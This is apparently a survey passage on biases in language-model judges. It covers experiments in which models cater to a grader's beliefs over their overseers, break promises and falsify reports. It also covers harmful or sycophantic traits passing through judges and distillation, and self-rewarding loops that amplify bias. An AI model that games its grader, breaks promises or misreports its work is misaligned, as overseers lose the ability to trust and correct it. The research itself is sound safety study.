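The method changes what a model believes about its grader. One copy of the model is fine-tuned on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which imply that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy is fine-tuned on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents describe how models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then write code. If the first uses single quotation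 marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The documents must describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials where the documents described only one authority, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might just have been trying to please its users.

The researchers repeated this for three coding-style questions and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. From the early to the late checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader over each of the other three. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main test settings and mixed in the other two.

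A second experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
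| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each case the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The last column shows the odds of breaking the promise under the first belief divided by the odds under the second. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

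The late checkpoint was dishonest less often than the early one (9% against 24%) when they believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the change. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, both o3 checkpoints mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

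Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints respond more strongly just because they absorb the documents better or reason for longer. They found that neither these nor the other explanations they considered accounted for the results. The small changes in conflicts without the grader also count against these explanations, since a model that absorbed the documents better should have reacted more strongly to all the authorities. Still, the checkpoints come from a single run, with no parallel run that used a different reward.

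Comparing models with and without extra training gives some support for a causal link. A version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests had an average shift in favour of the grader of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15 with extra training.

The grader's preferences in these experiments were invented, so the experiments don't measure bias in a real judge. The grader in the documents also scored code, which is often checked largely by programs. It is an inference that a chat model would cater in the same way to a language-model judge's preference for lists. If it did, removing the bonus for lists from the reward might not stop the model from writing them, because it could continue as long as it believed its judge preferred them.

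## Can a judge's scores pass on traits that the graded text does not show?

A careful reader can notice lists, refusals and goblins in a policy's answers. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up another model's trait from text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher model with a system prompt about loving cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

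The effect is inconsistent. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a prompt about wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt it had seen during training, and in 12.9% without it. They found the effect when they trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), but not when they updated the whole model. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find it with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). Susceptibility also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) covers three models and reports the strongest effect in Qwen and almost none in Ministral.

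In all these cases the teacher writes the text that the student learns from, whereas a judge only grades what the policy has written.

### A teacher that only scores

On-policy distillation lies between the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers on one kind of request, such as medical advice. The students started from the same original model and trained on harmless prompts.

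For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful but coherent answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, although the student had trained only on its own text. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the share rose to 24.5%. In another test, filtering out harmful-looking student answers before they could affect training left the final share about the same.

So a model can pass on a trait without writing anything. But this teacher supplies far more information than a judge does, because it scores each token separately. A 300-token answer gets 300 scores from the teacher, but only one score or a single preference label from a judge.

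### Preference labels on lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can pass on a trait. The student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the same model, acting as the judge, calculated each continuation's log-probability with a system prompt about loving cats and again with a neutral prompt. The continuation's score was the first value minus the second. The highest-scoring of the five became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

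After training the student on these pairs with DPO, the researchers asked it to choose its favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. They also trained a student on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the preference, swapping them should push the student away from the animal. They trained a control student on pairs that the judge had chosen with the neutral prompt alone.

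The table shows how much each student's preference for the target animal shifted relative to the control, presumably in percentage points of probability. The second round repeats the procedure, starting from the first round's students.

| Animal in the judge's prompt | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Gap between the two | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
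| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The labels moved the student in the expected direction for cats and lions, and swapping the labels reversed the shift. They had almost no effect for pandas. With DPO, the gap shrank over rounds for all three animals, although the paper's abstract describes the transmission as growing. The gap grew only with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists (for lions, from 2.26 to 3.72), where the effect started much smaller.

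The published margins of error match the sampling error for 50 questions, so they do not show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The judge also supplied more than the single bit that the paper describes. It chose two of five lists and picked a winner between them, so each prompt had 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits.

A larger weakness is that the judge compared its own probabilities under two prompts, which ordinary judges do not do. Magistrali and colleagues therefore also tried a more realistic judge, which read two lists and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". It saw each pair in both orders. When the bias came only from the judge's system prompt, the preference did not pass to the student. Students trained on the judge's labels preferred the target animal more strongly than students trained on swapped labels on 0% of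 questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures above 50%.

A judge fine-tuned to have the preference did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) when it also had the biased prompt, but not for cats (2%). The experiment therefore shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait when researchers extract it from the judge's probabilities, but not that a judge's stated choices reliably carry one.

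### Rewards for invented words

Subtracting the neutral score also makes the trait easier to pass on, because it removes what the biased and neutral judges have in common. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that this shared part makes up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their own set-up. They kept the shared part and trained with GRPO, so the student received one ordinary reward for each answer.

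The student models were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27, under rules that prevented it from writing the animals' names. The judge was the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that this judge assigned to the list.

Training changes a student for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, so Kim and Choi ran every experiment in pairs. Two students began with the same weights and prompts but had different judges. For example, one judge favoured sloths and the other favoured lemurs. After 80 training steps, the researchers compared how likely each student was to name a sloth rather than a lemur as its favourite animal.

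One configuration, in which Llama students wrote numbers, shows why the pairing was necessary. Across eight pairs, the likelihood of "sloth" relative to "lemur" fell to about 55% of its starting value under the sloth judge and about 46% under the lemur judge. The students generally drifted away from sloths, and the sloth judge reduced that drift. Without the lemur judge for comparison, the fall under the sloth judge would have looked like the opposite of transfer.

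Kim and Choi measure transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in log-likelihood ratio. Here, transfer is (−0.59 + 0.77)/2 = 0.09.

Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 combinations of two students, two sources of the judge's preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because too few of the untrained student's lists followed the format rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found transfer after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. An 18th narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 shifts were toward the judge's preference, and six came from lists of numbers. In the other 28 combinations, the effect may be absent or too small to detect. Under a stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the tests, only ten results remain, even with a looser threshold of 10%.

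The shifts are small. The average score over the 18 is about 0.035, which means the likelihood ratio between the two names differs between the paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035) ≈ 1.07. If one student gave the two names equal likelihood, the other would favour the judge's animal by 51.7% to 48.3%. The largest shift corresponds to a factor of 1.18.

To check that the judges' preferences caused the shifts, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into two parts:

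reward = average of the two scores + α × half the difference between them

When α = 1, each student gets its own judge's score, and when α = 0, both get the average of the judges' scores, which removes the judges' disagreement from training. In the two combinations tested, setting α to 0 removed the transfer, while the students' outputs changed as much as before and were just as valid. This result was expected, since two students with the same reward should not differ on average, but it rules out other differences between the paired runs as the cause of the shifts.

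A second intervention kept only the order of the eight scores in each group, not the distances between them. The trait still transferred, so the ranking alone can transmit it.

### From the judge's prompt to the student's answer

Kim and Choi describe four stages through which a judge's preference for sloths can affect a student that writes only numbers. The process can fail at any stage.

The first is emission, meaning that the preference must leave a trace in the judge's scores. In 45 of the 46 combinations tested, judges with different animals clearly disagreed more than judges with the same animal but different wording or training seeds. The traces have little to do with animals. Among invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Among numbers, judges tended to favour larger or smaller ones depending on the animal named in the prompt, but this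 did not follow the animals' real sizes.

Much of this tendency remained when the prompt was about hating the animal. Kim and Choi retrained six combinations with different prompts, and transfer appeared in five with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. The transferred trait may therefore be partly an association with a word, and calling it a preference may overstate it.

The second stage is absorption. The same weights produce a model's numbers and its answers about animals, so training the student to write one list more often slightly changes the probability that it says "sloth" elsewhere. The trait passes on only if the lists the judge scores highest happen to raise that probability. If they lower it, the student can move away from the judge's preference.

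Transfer, the third stage, requires these small pushes to add up over the 80 steps. Whether they will is hard to predict because the student keeps changing. In some runs, the judge's favourite lists had no clear effect on the preference at first but did later. In others, the direction of the push reversed.

At the last stage, behaviour, the shift must appear in the words that the student writes. A student can give "sloth" a higher probability inside a fixed sentence without becoming more likely to start a reply with "Sloth". When Kim and Choi sampled answers from students in 12 combinations, the choice of animal moved towards the judge's in only two, by less than one percentage point. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for the 12 tests.

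### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with traits that a developer would want to keep out of a model. They gave one judge a prompt expressing a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge a prompt expressing a love of being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The three pairs of traits, two students and two kinds of list made 12 combinations, each with 40 pairs of runs.

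Seven showed transfer at some point in training, and six still did at the end. In four of those six, the student had moved towards the judge's trait, and in the other two it had moved away. In the strongest case, a Qwen student that wrote invented words for the harsh judge became more likely to describe itself as harsh than its partner with the gentle judge.

The paper concludes that undesirable dispositions can reach a student's answers. Its evidence is the probability that students gave to statements about their own manner. The choices implied by those probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point, and the experiment did not test whether any student was ruder to users.

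Emission and absorption can both be measured before training starts, and here they helped predict transfer. The three combinations with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed, so the measurements predict a student's initial direction better than where it ends up.

### Does the judge have to resemble the student?

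When Kim and Choi used Qwen to judge Llama and Llama to judge Qwen, they detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations. They also detected none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges from both families. The preferences still affected these judges' scores, but the judges favoured different lists from those the student's own model would have favoured, and those lists did not move the student in a consistent direction.

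Each of these tests used only eight pairs of runs, compared with at least 16 for every established result in the main experiment, so they could have missed weak effects. However, when Kim and Choi pooled all the combinations, the effect was clearly larger when the student's own model was the judge. Since the larger judges failed, belonging to the same family as the student was not enough.

Distillation can pass on traits even when the teacher and student are different models. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from them in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They found some transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker than between matching models. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in the target animal's probability was 35.3 points when teacher and student came from the same model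 and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of the training data.

When teachers instead scored text that the student had written, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those teachers supplied probabilities for every possible next token, including the animal's name. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer in a related test. A judge that returns a single score does not give the student these token probabilities, so it cannot pass on a preference directly through them.

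Ordinary prose may carry traits between models better than numbers do. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept their original labels. They measured how much a prompt demanding extreme sycophancy increased a small OLMo 2 model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. If the gap in log-probability is 2.0 without the prompt and 2.5 with it, the pair scores 0.5 before an adjustment for length. This score is close to the one Magistrali and colleagues used to decide which answer wins, but here it decides which pairs enter the dataset.

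The researchers kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs and trained five models on them with DPO. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that had selected the data. Training on the selected pairs raised sycophancy more than training on a random subset did, and a prompt describing an evil AI had a similar effect on misalignment. A biased model that filters preference data could therefore affect models from other families, even if it changes no labels.

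A trait can also come from the models that write the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, though the researchers found no example of this behavior in the preference data. Training only on pairs in which Qwen3 32B's answer was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO apparently trained Olmo 3 toward that tendency as well as toward the larger model's higher quality.

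No judge labelled those pairs. The half of the data that a GPT judge labelled produced less than half of the full increase, probably because its preferred answers came from many different models. A judge that strongly preferred answers from one model family could reduce that variety, and the policy might then learn traits of that family that no individual answer reveals. This is an inference from the two findings, and the study did not test it.

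These results make it harder to choose a judge, because a judge closely related to the policy is the most likely to pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait. A judge from another model family makes this less likely, but it has its own preferences in length, layout and tone, which the policy can learn from ordinary rewards. On present evidence, these visible preferences are the greater concern. The hidden shifts that Kim and Choi measured changed a likelihood ratio by about 7% on average, whereas the 60/40 preference for lists in the earlier example could multiply the odds of a list by almost 58. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from 80 training steps and the second is a theoretical end point.

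Hidden transfer also requires the judge to have a trait that the policy lacks. The riskiest judge is therefore a near-copy of the policy with a different disposition, such as a fine-tuned version or the same model with a persona in its judging prompt. The wording of that prompt can also matter. In one of Kim and Choi's combinations, the student seemed to move away from the judge's preferred animal under one persona sentence, but not under two others expressing the same preference. A judging prompt that describes a stern examiner could in principle affect a policy in ways that the rubric does not cover, but neither experiment tested this with a judge that grades ordinary answers.

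## Does the bias grow when a model judges itself?

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 both graded some of their own answers during training. When the policy is its own judge, every update to the policy also changes the judge, so a bias in the judge could grow as training continues.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B supply its own preference labels. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round of self-rewarding training then had four steps:

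- The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
- The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the scores are averaged.
- The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt become a preference pair.
- DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although neither round added any examples of judging. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gain in win rate.

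### A growing habit or a growing bias?

A judge with a fixed bias can strengthen a habit in every round, so longer answers do not show that the judge's bias towards length grew. In the earlier example, the judge prefers lists 60% of the time, β = 1, and each round starts from the latest policy. Suppose that training on answers with more lists also raises the judge's preference for lists by five percentage points per round.

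| Round | Share of lists, judge stays at 60% | Share of lists, judge moves from 60% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 46% | 62% |
| 4 | 56% | 83% |

The habit grows in both columns, but the bias grows only in the last column. Researchers have to test the judge on the same material after each round to tell the two apart.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports such a test. Llama 3 8B answered prompts, judged its answers, and then compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was more accurate. The better judgements were then used to train it as a judge. The table shows how the model compared judgements before and after the first round of this training.

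| When comparing two judgements, the model picks | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| the one that gives the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| the one shown first | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| the one shown first, when both give the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |

Position bias and the preference for high scores both grew sharply. Position bias could grow because training changed the judge, whereas a policy with a separate judge cannot learn this bias. The preference for high scores also affected how the model graded answers. Its average score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Those answers came from the same model each time, so better writing cannot explain the rise. Scores close to the maximum leave less room to tell good answers from better ones.

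The evidence on length is less direct. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO-trained model's own probabilities to choose between its answers. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The paper argues that this compounds over rounds, because training on long winners produces longer candidates for the next. With a length penalty, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also corrected for length, by choosing the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. Over four rounds, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters.

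An earlier study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), found that self-bias can grow without any training. Six models repeatedly criticised and revised their own output in translation, constrained writing and mathematics. The revisions made the text more fluent, but the models increasingly overrated it. The effect was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback. The study shows that a model can become more biased about a text as it revises it, but does not test whether training makes a judge more biased.

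Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measured self-preference in the sense used here, which would require comparing the model's answers with equally good answers from other models after every round. We also can't assume that the traits a judge passes on will grow, because the hidden animal preferences described in the previous section weakened in a second round of DPO.

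### Why errors in answering and judging become linked

A model can make the same mistake when it answers and when it judges, as in the dry-air explanation for stale bread. If the judge is a separate model, training on its mistaken verdict makes the policy more likely to repeat the claim but doesn't change the judge. If the model judges itself, the same update can also make it more confident, when judging, that the claim is true.

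Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe how the labels a model trains on affect its judging in terms of gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. In a model with only two weights, for example, judging might improve fastest when the weights move in the direction (2, 1). If good labels move the weights by (1, 1), the effect on judging is proportional to 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so judging improves. If bad labels move them by (−1, 0.5), the effect is proportional to 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, so judging gets worse.

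The worse judge then produces worse labels for the next update. Zhu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small update has these effects. They do not prove that the errors must build up over many rounds, but they tested this experimentally.

### Freezing the judge

Zhu and colleagues measure a judge's reliability by its self-reward fidelity. When verdicts are "safe" or "unsafe", fidelity is the share of the model's current answers on which its own verdict matches an outside standard, here GPT-5. When verdicts are scores between 0 and 1, fidelity is the average of 1 − |outside score − own score|.

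A model can have high fidelity even if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If 90 of its 100 answers are safe and it calls all 100 safe, its fidelity is 90%, although it has missed all 10 unsafe answers.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and prompts that test safety. At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of Llama's answers safe, and Llama's fidelity as a judge was 84.8%. Llama wrote several answers to each prompt and labelled them. Zhu and colleagues then flipped a random share of the labels that agreed with GPT-5. Flipping 15% of them, for example, lowered the fidelity to 84.8% × 0.85 = 72.1%.

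After the model trained once on the corrupted labels, training split into two versions, each with two more updates and no further label flips. In one, the latest model judged its own new answers, as in ordinary self-rewarding training. In the other, a saved copy of the original model judged them. The policy kept learning in both, so the only planned difference was whether the judge changed with it.

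The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of safe answers. The figures for the first update are calculated from the totals that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Fidelity of the first labels | First update (shared) | Next two updates, evolving judge | Next two updates, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
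| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, most of the harm came from letting the judge change with the policy, rather than from the bad labels themselves. The policy lost half a point in the first update. After that, it stayed almost level with the frozen judge but lost another 12.8 points with the evolving judge, even though nobody corrupted any more labels.

The later loss does not increase steadily as fidelity falls. With the evolving judge, it was 9.2 points at 67.8% fidelity, less than at 72.1%. With the frozen judge, it was 0.4 points at 67.8%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because of this irregularity and because the comparison covers one model and one task. But the evolving judge did worse at every reported level of corruption, usually by a wide margin.

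### What random errors say about a biased judge

The injected errors were random flips that did not favour long answers, lists or the model's own style, so the experiment does not show that any of these preferences grows. It also cannot show that self-preference grows, because the judge saw only its own model's answers. A judge could lose fidelity by becoming too lenient with all answers, too strict, or erratic.

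The result still matters for biased judges. Random errors are normally less harmful than systematic ones, as the small loss in the first update at 72.1% fidelity suggests, yet even random errors started a decline in self-rewarding training. The labels in later rounds contained the judge's own errors, which may not have been random, but the fidelity measure does not show their direction.

A consistent bias might do more damage than random flips, or it might do less if it affects how the judge rates style but not how it rates safety. Researchers could test this with the same design by replacing the random flips with a known preference for lists, running the experiment with both an evolving and a frozen judge, and testing both judges on matched pairs after every round.

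### When self-judging works

Without added errors, self-rewarding training often succeeds. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went from 89.9% to 92.2% safe answers over three rounds, and its fidelity as a judge rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 86.6% to 90.1%. With a frozen judge, Llama reached 91.5% safe answers, and the judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%. The link between answering and judging can therefore help as well as harm, although here it raised Llama's share of safe answers by less than a point compared with the frozen judge.

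Under the same recipe with no added errors, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% safe answers to 45.4%, and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. A judge that called every answer safe would have ended with a fidelity of 45.4%, so the model may have come to approve nearly everything, though other mixtures of errors would give a similar figure. When Zhu and colleagues corrected 30% of its wrong labels, which raised the initial fidelity to about 80%, the model improved for a round or two and then levelled off. The judge's initial quality therefore seems to determine whether the loop improves or degrades the model, but the threshold differs between models and tasks.

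Yuan and colleagues also saw smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning than in other areas. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical explanation for the successes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds, while the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round. They describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

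That description depends on what counts as an error. In the proof, an answer's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to it, and the "optimal" answer is the one the model considers most likely. No judge reads the answer, and no outside standard enters the calculation. Under the formula for KL-penalised training with β = 1, this reward squares the ratio between two answers' probabilities in each round. Suppose a model blames dry air for stale bread 60% of the time and starch 40% of the time. Over three rounds, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, then about 5.1, then about 25.6, so the probability of the dry-air answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%.

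This counts as success in the theory because the model has become consistent. The guarantee also assumes that the ideal policy lies within the set of models being considered, that the model always gives its preferred answer some minimum probability, and that this answer stays clearly ahead of the next-best one. Fu and colleagues do explain why repeated rounds can make an uncertain model stable. This process will make the model more accurate if its preferred answers are mostly right, but it will strengthen any bias they reflect.

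Several methods try to prevent failures when a model trains on its own judgements. One trains the model to judge those judgements too, which raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length control. However, the biases described above also grew, and the developers stopped training the judge after two of the four rounds.

Another method, CREAM, checks whether models from successive rounds rank the same answers alike, and gives less weight to rankings that change. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B gave 56.4% safe answers with CREAM and 45.4% without it, both far below where it started. The remaining drop is not surprising, since a stable bias produces consistent rankings, which CREAM does not down-weight.

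Zhu and colleagues' method halves the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B finished at 84.4%, which supports the idea that changes to the judge cause much of the collapse.

### Loops within a run and across generations

The experiments above update the judge between rounds, but in reinforcement learning a self-judging model can change after every batch of answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied this faster loop by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

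| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% |
| The model judges its own answers | 13.4% |
| Majority vote among the model's answers | 33.0% |
| A program checks the answers | 38.9% |

Self-judging roughly halved the model's accuracy, whereas a majority vote improved it. But the vote also fails when most of the model's answers agree on the same mistake. Suppose 10 of 16 answers give the same wrong result, four are correct, and two give other wrong results. The vote rewards the 10 and gives nothing to the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If 14 answers agree on the mistake and one is correct, 15 rewards are wrong.

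Tan and colleagues found that such errors accumulated during training and increasingly consisted of rewards for wrong answers. In a separate experiment with artificial rewards and a fixed total amount of error, they found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. So there is good evidence that reward errors can grow within a run. But the main comparison has no frozen judge, so it can't separate growth caused by changes in the judge from growth caused by the policy producing more answers that an unchanged judge would misgrade.

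In the slowest loop, a model's judgements or outputs shape the training data of its successors. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one common route. Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected pages for FineWeb-Edu, a dataset for training new models. If Llama's ratings favoured a certain style of explanation, later models would be trained on more of it and might favour it when rating pages themselves. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's creature words describes a similar loop, in which outputs are reused in training, but does not isolate the loop's effect.

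In the closest experiment, from *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), image generators trained repeatedly on a mixture of real images and generated images selected by preference. One model's pictures gradually shifted towards the favoured warm colours, and the measured rewards levelled off in later rounds. Real images made up 40% to 50% of the data, which may have limited the drift. The generators did not judge their own pictures, so the experiment shows that a generator's bias can grow over repeated training, but not that a judge's bias grows with it.

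## Which corrections work?

A developer can correct a judge's verdicts, or correct the preference data and rewards that a policy learns from. Either way, the correction works only if the policy trained afterwards gives better answers without developing a new fault in place of the old one. Most studies check only whether the judge or reward model looks less biased on a fixed set of answers.

### Judging every pair in both orders

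The simplest correction is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the winner changes, which keeps position bias out of the labels. Pombal and colleagues also keep the winner when one order produces a winner and the other a tie.

Double judging takes twice as many judge calls and leaves fewer labels. The judge described earlier decides by content in half of all pairs and by position in the other half. With a shuffled order and one call per pair, 100 pairs yield 100 labels, 65% of them right. With two calls per pair, they yield about 50 labels, 80% of them right. Multiplying the number of labels by the square of their margin over chance, in percentage points, gives 100 × 15² = 22,500 for single calls and 50 × 30² = 45,000 for double calls. By this measure, double judging is twice as informative per pair but no more informative per call. A developer with plenty of answers does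 about as well by shuffling the order and judging more pairs.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for length, layout or self-preference. A judge biased toward lists picks the list in both orders, so the rule keeps that label. Because the rule discards verdicts that change with the order, labels that reflect a bias toward lists can make up a larger share of the labels that remain.

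### Adjusting scores for length

AlpacaEval corrects for length by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts. The regression splits the log-odds of a win into a part associated with the model and a part associated with the difference in length, and the length-controlled win rate leaves out the length part. Suppose a policy wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.405, and the regression attributes 0.3 of this to longer answers. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%.

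The adjustment can remove too much. If a policy's answers are longer because they are more complete, the regression may attribute the benefit of completeness to length. The adjustment also changes only the test score, so the policy still receives any reward the judge gives for length during training.

### Debiasing strategies compared

Soumik compared nine debiasing strategies on the five judges described earlier. The most effective one raised agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. These three gains remained significant after a correction for testing many combinations of judge and strategy, a few of which would look significant by chance. A gain of 4.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B did not, and the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller.

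Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheaper judges, had the best result. It reached 71.0% agreement using a strategy called Combined Budget, at about $0.001 per verdict. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% using the same strategy, at about 15 times the cost.

A judge's agreement can rise simply because it makes fewer random errors, so higher agreement does not show whether any bias fell, or which one. A strategy can also introduce a bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, for example, gave GPT-4o a padding bias. Plain instructions failed to stop the typed decision models' position bias or gpt-oss-120b's high scores for self-praising refusals. A developer therefore has to test each prompt on the judge that will use it.

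### Why a panel can fail

Pombal and colleagues had the largest judge from each of five model families vote on the IFEval criteria. The majority was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Voting can reduce self-preference because a judge's undeserved support for its own answer decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and less from mixing families.

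A majority vote cannot correct an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each err on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority errs on only 5.8%. But if half of each judge's errors fall on the same 10% of pairs, where all five make the same mistake, and the rest are independent, the majority errs on 11%. Adding more judges of this kind cannot bring that below 10%. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of different models tend to become more alike as the models improve, so the second case may be more realistic.

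Majority voting amplifies a preference that the judges share. If each of five judges independently picks the answer formatted as a list in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the majority picks it in 68%, and with 21 judges it does so in 83%. Averaging the judges' probabilities avoids this increase but does not reduce the original 60%.

Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed. This filter also fails to remove criteria that all the judges misread in the same way, because the judges agree on them.

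### Pulling judges towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to correct each judge's verdicts. It rates models with Elo, the chess rating system, which changes a model's rating after each comparison by K × (result − expected result). With equal ratings and K = 32, a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. Based on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, the network can lower K or count the win as less than 1. With K = 10 and a win that counts as 0.7, the winner gains only 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points.

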